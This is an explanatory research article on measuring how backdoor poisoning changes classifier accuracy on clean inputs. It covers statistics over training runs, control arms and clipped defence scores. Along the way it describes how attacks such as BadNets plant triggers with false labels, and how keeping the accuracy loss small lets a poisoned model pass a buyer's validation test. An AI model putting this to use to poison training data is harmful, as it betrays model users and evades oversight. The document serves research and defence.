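# Measuring how backdoor poisoning changes accuracy on clean inputs, and how many training runs it takes to trust a small change

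## What a backdoor is and why accuracy on clean inputs is measured

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of road sign. Training adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a collection of example pictures, called the training set, so anyone who can alter the training set can alter the classifier. In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker changes part of the training set so that the trained classifier gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. A trigger can be a patch of pixels, a word or a sound. The classifier still responds normally to inputs without the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the attack in similar terms and dates the first one to 2017.

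Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out that first attack in *BadNets*. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in the ordinary images. They copied a random share of the training images, gave each copy the bright pixel and a false label, and added the copies to the training set. A picture of a 7 might then appear twice, once unchanged with the label 7 and once with a bright corner and the label 0.

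Training now has to fit both the thousands of ordinary 7s labelled 7 and the mislabelled copies, and the only feature that reliably separates the two groups is the bright corner. To fit all of these examples, the model must learn weights that let a bright corner override the shape of the digit. It still classifies a plain 7 as a 7, because the mislabelled examples all have the bright corner.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), computes it as the number of altered images divided by the size of the original training set. When the attacker adds copies, as in *BadNets*, the rate depends on whether the total includes them. If 1,000 copies are added to 10,000 images, they are 10% of the original set but 9.1% of the enlarged one, so a reported rate of 10% may mean slightly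 different things in two papers.

Some attackers leave the labels alone and alter only the images. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives the usual names, "dirty-label" for attacks with false labels and "clean-label" for those without. The "clean" in "clean-label" refers to the label of a poisoned training image, while a clean input is one without the trigger.

How the attacker gains access also matters for the measurement. Li and colleagues describe users who train on someone else's data, users who hand the whole training job to an outside platform, and users who download a finished model. A data supplier can change only the data, but a platform can also change the training settings. In some of their digit attacks, Gu and colleagues changed the step size and batch size to get the training to converge. A poisoned model made that way differs from the clean model in its training settings as well as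 its data.

Researchers judge a backdoor attack by two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly (Li and colleagues call it "benign accuracy"). Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) already paired a high success rate, for example above 90%, with high accuracy on pristine test inputs. Both scores are needed because a digit classifier that answers "0" to everything has an attack success rate of 100% for the target 0, but a clean accuracy of about 10%.

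Changes in clean accuracy are measured in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A fall from 94.4% to 94.2% is 0.2 percentage points. The same fall raises the share of errors from 5.6% to 5.8%, which is about 3.6% more errors, so readers need to know which kind of figure a paper reports. Some papers report fractions instead. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) lists an accuracy drop beside the attack success rate for each poisoning rate, and a drop of 0.0330 there means 3.3 percentage points.

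### Who needs the number

The clean-accuracy change is the average clean accuracy of poisoned models over repeated trainings, minus that of comparable models trained without the backdoor. A negative value is a loss of accuracy. Several parties need different things from this measurement.

An attacker wants the change in accuracy on clean inputs to be too small to notice. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) writes this as a requirement that the backdoored model and the benign model have approximately equal accuracy on benign test data. The formula does not specify how close the two accuracies must be.

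For the buyer of a model, Gu and colleagues give a sharper rule. In their scenario a user sends the design of a network and a training set to an outside trainer, who returns the trained weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer and tests the model on a validation set, a batch of labelled examples that the trainer has never seen. The user accepts the model only if

accuracy on the validation set ≥ a*,

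where a* is a target fixed in one of several ways. It can come from what the user knows or requires of the task, from the accuracy of a simpler model that the user trains in-house, or from a service contract with the trainer.

Gu and colleagues treat "does not reduce accuracy" and "reaches a*" as the same goal, but a model can reach a* even if the backdoor has reduced its accuracy. If honest training would give 94.4% and the user asks for 94%, the attacker can lower accuracy by 0.4 points and still pass the user's test. The user cannot measure this loss without an honestly trained copy of the same model, which they went to an outside trainer to avoid making. If a* is very close to what honest training achieves, an honest model can fail the test by chance. Gu and colleagues concluded that validation testing alone does not detect their attack, in which the error on clean digits rose by at most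 0.17 points.

A defender wants to know whether a drop in accuracy could reveal the attack, and for poisoning in general it often can. NIST describes "availability" attacks, which degrade a model on all its inputs, and notes that routine monitoring of accuracy usually exposes them. One old defence, Region of Non-Interest, discards any training example whose addition lowers the model's accuracy. NIST lists it as a defence against availability attacks, but it would probably do little against a backdoor. If all the poisoned examples together lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a point, the defender would have to detect one example's share of that drop.

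Researchers also use the change in clean accuracy to rank attacks. Li and colleagues state the convention that the higher both scores are, the better the attack. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which deals with classifiers for networks of linked items, compares several attacks by clean accuracy over five runs each and counts a drop as a failure of the attack's purpose. Ranking requires the most precise measurement, because an error of half a point, which a buyer with a loose threshold can tolerate, could reverse the order of two attacks that differ by 0.2 points.

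### Twenty images

Suppose a researcher trains one classifier on clean data and another on poisoned data, then tests both on the same 10,000 trigger-free images. The clean model scores 94.4% and the poisoned one 94.2%, a net difference of 20 images. The poisoned model might fail on 200 images that the clean one gets right, and get 180 right that the clean one gets wrong.

The poison may have caused the difference. The false labels may have pulled the weights slightly away from where they would otherwise have settled.

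The change in accuracy may also come from the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates the random choices in a run (one complete training). *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) lists the usual random choices: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and the alterations, such as shifts or flips, that many procedures apply to the images. With a new seed, the same procedure on the same data produces a different network with a somewhat different score. These differences are large enough to matter here. Jordan's runs on a standard set of photographs averaged 94.42% with a typical deviation of about 0.15 points, and *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found that the seed alone could explain a gap of 0.5 points.

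Measured accuracy also depends on which images are in the test set. Its 10,000 images are a sample from a much larger population of images the classifier might be given, and the accuracy that matters in use is the accuracy on that population, which Jordan calls distribution-wise accuracy. A model whose distribution-wise accuracy is 94.4% will typically score about 0.23 points above or below that on any particular 10,000 images (the square root of 0.944 × 0.056 / 10,000). Testing both models on the same images removes some of this error, but not all of it, because an unusually hard test set lowers both scores. If the researcher split the test set into two halves of 5,000, as Jordan did, the poisoned model might classify 25 fewer images correctly than the clean model on one half and 5 more on the other.

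A researcher cannot tell these causes apart from one pair of runs, which gives a single number, 20 images, to which at least three things could have contributed. More runs with new seeds help the researcher estimate the seed's effect, using the standard deviation, the standard error and the confidence interval.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Five clean runs that differ only in their seed might score 94.2, 94.3, 94.4, 94.5 and 94.6%, for a mean of 94.4%. The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically lie from the mean. Here, the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.10. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 0.025, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.16 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of runs fall within two standard deviations of the mean. More runs give a better estimate of the standard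 deviation but don't make it shrink, because the spread is a property of the training procedure.

The standard error describes how far the mean of the five runs is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many runs, and it does shrink as runs are added. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, calculates it by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size. For the five runs that is 0.16 / √5, or 0.07 points, and halving it would take 20 runs in total. Habibzadeh checks the formula by simulating 10,000 blood-sugar surveys of 36 people each. With a standard deviation of 30, the formula gives a standard error of 5, and the means of the simulated surveys had a spread of 5.01.

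*Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments* uses "sample size" to mean the number of replicates. Here, a replicate is a complete training run with its own seed. Testing one model on 10,000 images therefore gives a sample size of one, and it can't show how accuracy would differ with another seed.

Habibzadeh's rule for a 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus two standard errors, which gives 94.26 to 94.54% for the five runs. This interval is too narrow because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The usual correction, from a table of Student's t distribution, replaces the 2 with 2.78 and widens the interval to between 94.2 and 94.6%. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* shows the same effect for the mean plus or minus one standard error, which is a 68% interval in large samples but only a 58%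 interval with three measurements.

The "±" in a results table can mean a standard deviation or a standard error, so it is worth checking which one is reported. The same five runs can be written as "94.4 ± 0.16" with the standard deviation or "94.4 ± 0.07" with the standard error. Habibzadeh remarks that many authors choose the standard error to make their data look less variable than they are.

The "95%" is also easy to misread. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives the strict meaning: if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them, on average, would contain the true value. The percentage describes how often the method succeeds over many uses, not the probability that any single interval is right. Habibzadeh uses the common shorthand that one can be 95% confident the true mean lies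 in the interval, which is easily taken to mean that probability. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies of how people read these statistics, found this mistake widespread even among people with advanced training. The 95% also depends on the application being valid. If a researcher drops a run because its score looked bad, the interval no longer has 95% coverage.

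Researchers can put an interval around the change in clean accuracy itself. Suppose a set of clean and poisoned runs gives an estimated change of −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.1. The interval includes zero, so the runs are compatible with a backdoor that doesn't affect clean accuracy, but they are equally compatible with a loss of 0.4 points. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading such a result as proof of no effect, and a paper that reported "clean accuracy is unaffected" on this evidence would be making that mistake.

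## Defining the change and choosing the clean model to compare with

A confidence interval for the clean-accuracy change needs a definite quantity to aim at. That quantity is

Δ = E[A_poisoned] − E[A_clean],

where A is the clean accuracy of one run and E stands for the average over endlessly many runs of the same kind. In practice researchers subtract the mean of a few clean runs from the mean of a few poisoned ones, and both means carry error. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which plants backdoors in language models, has a well-matched clean control, the identical training pipeline without the poison. But it has only one clean run per model size against three poisoned ones, so any luck in the clean run goes straight into the difference.

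"Runs of the same kind" can mean several things. A poisoned run depends on the initial weights, the data order and the random alterations of the images (augmentation), and also on which examples the attacker alters, which class the attacker targets and what the trigger looks like. A researcher can let each of these vary from run to run or hold it fixed, and each choice changes the question they are answering.

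| Held fixed in every run | Question that the runs then answer |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | How does poison change models trained from this one starting point? |
| Data order and augmentation | How does poison change accuracy under this one sequence of batches? |
| Poisoned examples | How does this particular poisoned dataset change accuracy? |
| Target class | How does a backdoor aimed at this class change accuracy? |
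| Trigger | How does a backdoor with this trigger change accuracy? |

A company that has found one poisoned dataset on its servers may well want to know the change in clean accuracy for that dataset alone. Someone who claims that "this attack lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points" needs to vary the poisoned examples across training runs, and probably the target class too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, that attack performance often fluctuates a lot when researchers repeat an attack with a new random choice of poisoned examples. They measured attack success, and clean accuracy may be steadier.

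One seed often sets several of these things at once. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of small add-on modules for language models, a single seed sets the poisoned examples, the initial weights and the data order. Averaging runs with different seeds then averages over all three, which is fine for estimating Δ but can't show which one caused the spread. In the study's one-seed sweep, clean accuracy was 95.7% with no poisoned examples, 97.4% with five and 94.8% with fifty. The scores change in steps of about 0.9 points, so each step is probably a single prompt in a test set of a little over a hundred.

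Researchers must also choose whether to include models in which the attack failed. In *TARE*, an audit of how researchers measure the drawbacks of backdoor defences, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained eleven models with WaNet, an attack triggered by slightly warping the image. In three of them the backdoor worked only partly, with attack success between 37% and 75%. An attacker would discard those three models, and a researcher can do the same, but Δ then describes only successful backdoors.

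### Signs and names

Many papers report an "accuracy drop", which has the opposite sign to Δ, so a drop of 0.3 is a Δ of −0.3 and a negative drop is a gain. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports drops. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), on poisoned image generators, reports signed changes next to a row for clean data, so a fall in test accuracy from 84.10% to 82.71% appears as −1.39. Anyone combining results from both has to flip the sign of one set.

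"Clean accuracy drop" can also refer to two different comparisons. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a software platform for testing attacks and defences, defines an attack's drop as the difference in accuracy between the benign model and the backdoored one. It defines a defence's drop as the difference in accuracy before and after applying the defence, and points out that the term has both meanings. Suppose a benign model scores 95.4%, the backdoored model 95.1% and the same backdoored model after a defence 93.9%. The attack's drop is 0.3 points and the defence's is 1.2 points, but only the attack's drop is relevant to Δ.

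Removing a backdoor doesn't account for all of the 1.2 points either. Xu and colleagues ran eight defences on almost poison-free models trained the same way as their poisoned ones. Seven of the defences also lowered these models' accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 points on average, and the eighth ruined the models.

### Three ways to insert the poison

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker wants 450 images that carry a trigger and the false label 0, made from 50 images in each of the other nine classes. Training adjusts the weights once per batch of 50 images, and each adjustment is called a step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

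| Scheme | Training images | Labelled 0 | Labelled with each other class | Ordinary images lost | Steps per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | none | 1,000 |
| Alter images in place | 50,000 | 5,450 | 4,950 | 50 from each other class | 1,000 |
| Add altered copies | 50,450 | 5,450 | 5,000 | none | 1,009 |
| Replace class-0 images with altered copies | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 450 from class 0 | 1,000 |

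*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines poisoning as altering images in place. If the attacker doesn't change the labels, the number of images in each class stays the same.

Adding copies lengthens training. Over 100 epochs, the poisoned model in the example trains for 900 more steps than the clean one. That hardly matters at this poisoning rate, but copies equal to 20% of the original set would lengthen training by a fifth. The researcher can fix the number of steps instead of epochs, though the poisoned model is then trained on each ordinary image less often. Either choice is acceptable, but the paper has to state which was used. The mismatch is larger when the attacker starts from a finished model. The version of BadNets in *TrojanZoo* retrains a benign model on triggered images, so a fair clean control would be that benign model after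 the same amount of further training on clean data.

The in-place and added-copy schemes with false labels also leave the training set with more 0s than before, which may bias the model towards predicting 0. Replacement avoids this, but removes 9% of the genuine examples of one class. Overall accuracy can hide the damage. If the model gets 3 points worse on class 0 and stays the same elsewhere, overall accuracy on a balanced test set falls by only 0.3 points. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for defences, where overall clean accuracy does not establish how much of each class's accuracy survives a repair. Reporting Δ for the target class separately takes no extra training.

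### Control arms that separate the causes

A comparison with the untouched dataset gives the total effect of everything the attacker did. To find out which part of the poisoning matters, a researcher needs further control arms, meaning groups of runs in which only some of the changes are present. For the in-place scheme there are three useful ones:

- Remove the 450 images and put nothing in their place. This measures the effect of having less ordinary data.
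- Give the same 450 images the false label 0 but leave out the trigger. This measures the effect of wrong labels that the model can't tie to any visible mark.
- Add the trigger to the 450 images but keep their true labels. This measures the effect of the altered pixels, probably negligible for one bright dot and less obviously so for a pattern across the whole picture.

Suppose the average scores were 94.4% for the untouched data, 94.3% with the images removed, 93.6% with false labels alone, 94.4% with the trigger alone and 94.2% with the full poison. Missing data would account for about half of the 0.2-point loss. The false labels would reduce accuracy much more without the trigger than with it. The separate effects need not add up to the total. With the added-copy scheme, the removal arm is the untouched dataset.

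*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* comes close to including the false-label arm because it tests both label flipping and backdoor poisoning. Label flipping visibly degraded ordinary performance, while backdoor poisoning changed clean accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 1.15 points for any classifier at any poisoning rate tested. These results fit the idea that the trigger keeps the false labels from affecting predictions on ordinary images, but a strict test would put the same false labels on the same images in both arms.

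Even a plain clean control can be hard to obtain. The BackdoorBench software does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues trained most of their controls with ten poisoned images out of 50,000. They used one image where ten were enough to install the backdoor, and accepted a control only if attack success stayed below 5%. They also bypassed the restriction and trained some controls with no poison, which changed their estimates of the accuracy lost to defences by at most 0.35 points. A difference of that size matters little when the loss is several points, but it could exceed a Δ of 0.2.

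With BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, the clean controls were 2.06 points more accurate than the poisoned models over eleven seeds, with a 95% interval from 1.90 to 2.23, so Δ was about −2.1, a clear loss. At that rate the poison replaces 5,000 ordinary images, and a removal arm would show how much of the loss comes from losing those images.

### A careful design with no clean model

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) used the replacement scheme so that changes in class size could not affect performance. They copied images from the other classes, leaving the originals in place, then added a trigger to the copies, gave them the target label and replaced genuine target-class images with them. They trained three network architectures on CIFAR-10 and on 4,242 flower photographs in five classes, using four kinds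 of trigger, including a black square and a faint wave pattern over the whole image.

Their "poison-rate" is the share of the target class that they replaced, so it is much larger than the poisoning rate in this report's sense. Replacing 10% of the 710 daisies poisoned 71 images, or 1.8% of the flower images in their count. On CIFAR-10, the same setting poisons 1% of the images.

The main experiment had 180 runs, one for each combination of four triggers, three architectures and fifteen target classes (five flower classes and ten CIFAR-10 classes). Each run had its own random data split and its own random choice of poisoned images. Each entry in the results tables is an average over target classes, so it combines five runs for flowers or ten for CIFAR-10.

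This would be a good basis for estimating Δ if the tables included matching runs with the original target-class images left in, but they don't. Every model was first trained on poisoned data, and the rows marked "Retrained" show the same models after further training on a separate clean set.

The accuracy table instead compares two validation sets, one partly poisoned and one clean. With the black square, ResNet-50 scored 89% on the poisoned flower set and 88% on the clean one, and NasNet scored 93% on both CIFAR-10 sets. Truong and colleagues infer from such small gaps that poisoned data may be hard to detect from a model's performance.

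That is useful to a developer whose only validation data comes from the poisoned source, but it doesn't show how training on poison changed the model. If clean training would have given 90% accuracy on both sets and poisoned training gave 88% on both, the gap between the sets would be zero, but Δ would be −2 points. The gap was also bound to be small. If 1% of the validation images carry the poison, as in the CIFAR-10 training data, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only one point.

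Nothing else in the paper can replace the missing control. The retrained models had extra data and extra training, and they started from poisoned weights. Truong and colleagues reproduced published accuracies to check their training procedure, but they used the full training set for that check, while the models in the experiments had only about 60% of the data.

They also found that accuracy on the poisoned validation set fell steadily as they replaced more of the target class, and they note that this leaves fewer genuine target-class images. To test whether the missing images explain the drop, one could train a control model on data with the same target-class images deleted and some of the remaining ones repeated in their place. This keeps the class counts fixed without adding poison.

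### Choices that tilt the comparison

The poisoned and clean models need the same tuning. If a researcher keeps the best of several step sizes for the poisoned model but uses the default for the clean one, the measured Δ is too high and can hide a real drop in accuracy. Gu and colleagues retuned some of their poisoned digit models (see "Changes reported for image and graph models"). Abad and colleagues list biased selection of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, among the gaps they found in defence evaluations.

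Training settings can affect clean accuracy more than the poison does. Most training procedures shrink the step size as training goes on, which lets the weights settle. Xu and colleagues found that the BackdoorBench configuration for WaNet schedules the first reduction for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so it never takes effect. The attack's original release used the same schedule for a much longer run. Xu and colleagues trained WaNet models and clean controls both ways, changing only the schedule.

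A researcher who skipped the controls might take a clean baseline from a published table. Wu and colleagues give one clean accuracy per dataset and architecture. For CIFAR-10 with the same network (PreAct-ResNet18), it is 93.65%. Here are the two comparisons side by side.

| Schedule for the WaNet models | Poisoned model | Clean control, same schedule | Δ against the control | Δ against the published 93.65% |
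|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size never shrinks | 90.05% | 91.50% | −1.45 | −3.60 |
| Step size shrinks | 92.69% | 94.18% | −1.49 | −0.96 |

Compared with matched controls, the attack lowers clean accuracy by about 1.5 points under either schedule. Compared with the published baseline, the drop appears to be 3.6 points or 1.0, depending on the schedule, which has nothing to do with the poison. The published figure would have been close enough for BadNets, whose clean controls averaged 93.71% under the shipped schedule, but a researcher could only know that after training the controls.

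Some researchers introduce another bias by reporting the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the highest test accuracy. If ten checkpoints scatter independently around the same level with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best will on average score about 0.15 points too high. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the real figure is likely smaller. The bias largely cancels if both arms select checkpoints in the same way, but not if the poisoned model's score comes from its best epoch and the clean baseline's from its last. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set avoids this bias in both arms.

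Some experiments limit the change in clean accuracy by design. When Pang and colleagues compared triggers of different sizes, they limited each attack's training iterations to keep its drop in clean accuracy under 3%. This makes the comparison of attack success fair, but the drops in those runs reflect the 3% limit as well as the attacks.

### Scores that clip at zero

Some benchmarks fold clean accuracy into a single score. Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rate, or DER:

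DER = [max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

Both drops compare the model before and after a defence. The max(0, ·) sets any negative drop to zero, so a fall in clean accuracy lowers the defence's score, but a rise doesn't increase it.

If a defence has no real effect on clean accuracy, five runs might still show drops of 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.3 points from noise alone, which average zero. Clipping the negative values to zero raises the average to 0.08. The defence then appears to reduce clean accuracy by 0.08 points, and its average DER falls by half that amount.

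Averaging more runs doesn't remove this penalty if the drops are clipped first. When the noise follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, the clipped drops average s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. For s = 0.2 points that is again 0.08, which is too small to matter in most tables, but the penalty grows with the noise. Xu and colleagues' interval for ANP, a defence that prunes neurons, implies that the accuracy clean controls lost to it varied by about 3 points from run to run. A defence that varied this much but caused no loss on average would appear to lower accuracy by 1.2 points, and it would rank below an equally harmless but steadier one.

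Clipping also hides real gains. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), which introduced the defence TSBD, reports an average clean accuracy of 91.34% before the defence and 91.70% after it. When Xu and colleagues reran TSBD on clean controls for WaNet, accuracy rose by 1.11 points if the step size had never shrunk in training and fell by 2.59 points if it had. The gain seems to come at least partly from finishing the model's incomplete training. A signed average would show the gain, which is a reason to check the starting model, whereas DER counts it as zero.

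*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) still uses DER to compare its method with earlier defences. It also sets its own detection threshold where DER is highest, which can make the method look better than it is if the same test data are used to set the threshold and make the comparison. The BackdoorBench leaderboard lists the clean accuracies themselves, so a reader can average the signed differences without clipping them.

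## Why poisoning might lower or raise clean accuracy, and by how much

Poisoning could lower clean accuracy in at least four ways. It may leave fewer clean examples to train on, put false labels on recognisable pictures, cause the model to mistake clean inputs for triggered ones, or take up part of the model's capacity. It might also raise accuracy by acting as a mild regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training set too closely. A rough estimate of the size of each effect helps a researcher judge whether a reported change is plausible.

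### Fewer clean examples

Test error usually falls as the training set grows. A common approximation is

error = c × n^(−b),

where n is the number of training examples and c and b are constants fitted to measurements. If the attacker removes a share f of the examples, error rises by a factor of (1 − f)^(−b), which is close to 1 + bf when f is small. Losing 1% of the data therefore raises error by about b percent of itself. With 6% error and b = 0.5, error goes from 6% to 6.03%, a loss of 0.03 points.

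The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports exponents for networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection: 0.309 when only the model's first guess counts and 0.488 when any of its first five guesses can be correct. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports 0.62, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites work that found 0.3 and 0.7. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) tabulates more values by dataset and architecture. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) covers 19 architectures and five datasets and finds that the exponents cluster by dataset, so a value from the same dataset is the best guess.

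The power law may not hold. It is less clear for CIFAR-10 than for other datasets in that comparison, and in *On the Dynamics of Inference and Learning* (2022) an exponential curve fitted a small CIFAR-10 network better than a power law did. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) adds a floor to the formula, an error that no amount of data removes. If the floor accounts for 2 of the 6 points of error, only the other 4 grow, and the accuracy loss is 0.02 points. These differences matter little at a poisoning rate of 1%, since any b from 0.3 to 0.7 gives a loss between 0.02 and 0.04 points.

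Xu and colleagues' clean controls for BadNets had an error of 6.29%, so losing a tenth of the data at 10% poisoning should lower accuracy by 0.34 points if b = 0.5, or 0.48 if b = 0.7. The measured drop was 2.06 points. Missing data could explain all of it only if b were about 2.7, so most of the drop probably has another cause.

A researcher can estimate b for their own setup by training clean models on half the data. If b is 0.5, a 6% error would rise to about 8.5%. A few runs are enough to measure an increase of that size, but not a change of 0.03 points.

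### A dose experiment without false labels

A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, so mislabeling can't explain a change in clean accuracy. For *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. They put a trigger on 1,000 to 4,000 of the 5,000 training images in the target class. They tried random noise, a faint blend with a picture from another class, and a perturbation of their own design, each at three strengths.

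Yu and colleagues report each score as an average of three runs, in whole percentages. In the table below, each row for a poisoned model averages its scores over the nine triggers, and the clean row comes from a separate baseline in the same paper. The last column applies the power law to the target class alone, with b = 0.5, and assumes that poisoned images contribute nothing as ordinary examples.

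| Poisoned images | Overall clean accuracy | Target-class accuracy | Target-class loss (points) | Loss expected from missing data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 94% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 90.8% | 90.7% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 3,000 | 90.2% | 89.7% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 4,000 | 89.4% | 88.1% | 5.9 | 7.4 |

Missing data would explain roughly all of the accuracy loss at high doses but only part of the loss at 1,000 images. Error in the baseline may account for some of the difference, since the whole drop from 0 to 1,000 images depends on that one measurement. Entries can be off by a point or two even after averaging three runs. For one trigger at 1,000 images, the paper lists an overall accuracy of 90% in one table and 92% in another, apparently for the same setup. The decline from 1,000 to 4,000 images is more trustworthy because it is averaged over nine triggers.

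Over that range, accuracy fell by 3.3 points on the target class and 2.0 points overall. The target class is a tenth of the test set, so it accounts for only about 0.3 points of the overall drop. The other nine classes must have lost an average of about 1.9 points each, although the attacker did not modify their images. Perhaps the network had too few unmodified images of the target class to learn its boundary, and misclassified some similar images from other classes as the target.

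The harm was still greatest in the target class, as expected, since all the altered images come from it. The more classes there are, the less this harm shows in overall accuracy. With 100 classes of equal size, a 10-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The same arithmetic can help identify a suspicious result. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Yu and colleagues poisoned 0.8% of the training images, all from one class, and clean accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. That class makes up 1% of the test set, so getting all its images wrong would lower accuracy by less than 1 point. The remaining 3 points must come from the 99 untouched classes, from noise, or from a clean control that didn't match.

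Yu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, clean error is at most (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) times the error on the poisoned training set, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. Here α is the poisoned share of the target class. The multiplier is 4.5 at 1,000 poisoned images and 12 at 4,000. If a network fits its training set almost perfectly, the first term is nearly zero, but the remaining terms also grow with α. The bound is therefore consistent with the direction of the trend but doesn't predict its size.

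### False labels on recognisable pictures

Labelling a picture of a 7 as a 0 removes one clean example and also teaches the model something false. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse this effect in a simple two-layer network. Suppose m of n training examples have false labels. Early in training, the n − m clean examples push the weights towards useful features, while the m mislabelled ones push the other way. The net push is proportional to n − 2m, so one mislabelled example does as much harm as losing two clean ones. Doubling the earlier estimate would give a loss of 0.06 points at a 1% poisoning rate. This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes how fast the network learns, not its final accuracy.

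Poisoned examples should do less harm once the network has learned the trigger, because examples it already fits barely change the weights. In Li and Liu's experiment on CIFAR-10 with 5% BadNets poisoning, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster than the loss on clean ones during the first five epochs.

If the network can't recognise the trigger, the loss in clean accuracy depends on how it handles conflicting labels. At a 1% poisoning rate, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training picture would copy a false label about 1% of the time and lose about 1 percentage point. One that uses the majority label among similar pictures would lose almost nothing.

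The loss in clean accuracy also has an upper limit for an ideal learner, one with unlimited data that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the poisoned mixture. The best clean classifier ignores the trigger and adds at most one error per poisoned example to the errors it makes on clean examples. The learner's classifier can't make more errors in total than this one. At a poisoning rate p, its clean error is therefore at most p/(1 − p) above the best possible, which is 1.0 point at 1%, 5.3 at 5% and 11.1 at 10%. The 2.06-point loss from BadNets at 10% is well below this limit.

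Li and Liu also trained networks on 2,000 to 10,000 MNIST images at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. For a given number of training images, clean accuracy varied by at most 0.22 points across all the rates. The scores change in steps of about 0.05 points, so 0.22 points is probably a difference of four test images. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 training images raised accuracy by 0.48 to 0.75 points. The comparison doesn't include a 0% poisoning rate, so it can't show how accuracy changes between no poisoning and 1%.

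False labels probably harm different classes than a clean-label attack does. The model learns to predict the target class, 0, too often, so accuracy on genuine 0s may rise while accuracy on each of the other nine classes falls slightly. A researcher can detect this damage by counting the clean images from other classes that the model labels as 0 and comparing that count with the clean control's.

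### Clean inputs mistaken for triggered ones

A clean image of a digit would almost never contain the bright corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger, but a faint pattern is more likely to occur by chance. If one clean test image in 1,000 happens to resemble a triggered one, these accidental matches lower clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyse how this risk depends on the trigger. In their model there are two classes, and the attacker adds the same vector to every poisoned input and labels it 0. They measure risk, the average distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the true ones, and prove that

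clean risk ≤ R/(1 − ρ) + C × [T/(1 − ρ)]^α.

Here ρ is the poisoning rate and R is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture. C and α depend on how one measures distance (this α is unrelated to Yu and colleagues' α). T is the tail probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of its class, measured along the trigger's direction.

T is smaller when the trigger is longer or points in a direction in which clean data vary little. A higher poisoning rate raises the upper bound on clean risk. The corresponding bound for triggered inputs has ρ in place of 1 − ρ, so too little poison weakens the attack. For Gaussian data, the best direction is the one with the least variance, and the squared length of the trigger must grow with the logarithm of n. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, such as a pixel that is always dark, a trigger of any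 length works.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's risks shrink as fast as the clean model's as the training data grows, up to a constant factor, so a poisoned model with twice the clean model's risk could qualify. The theory is useful for ranking triggers but not for distinguishing a Δ of −0.02 from one of −0.5.

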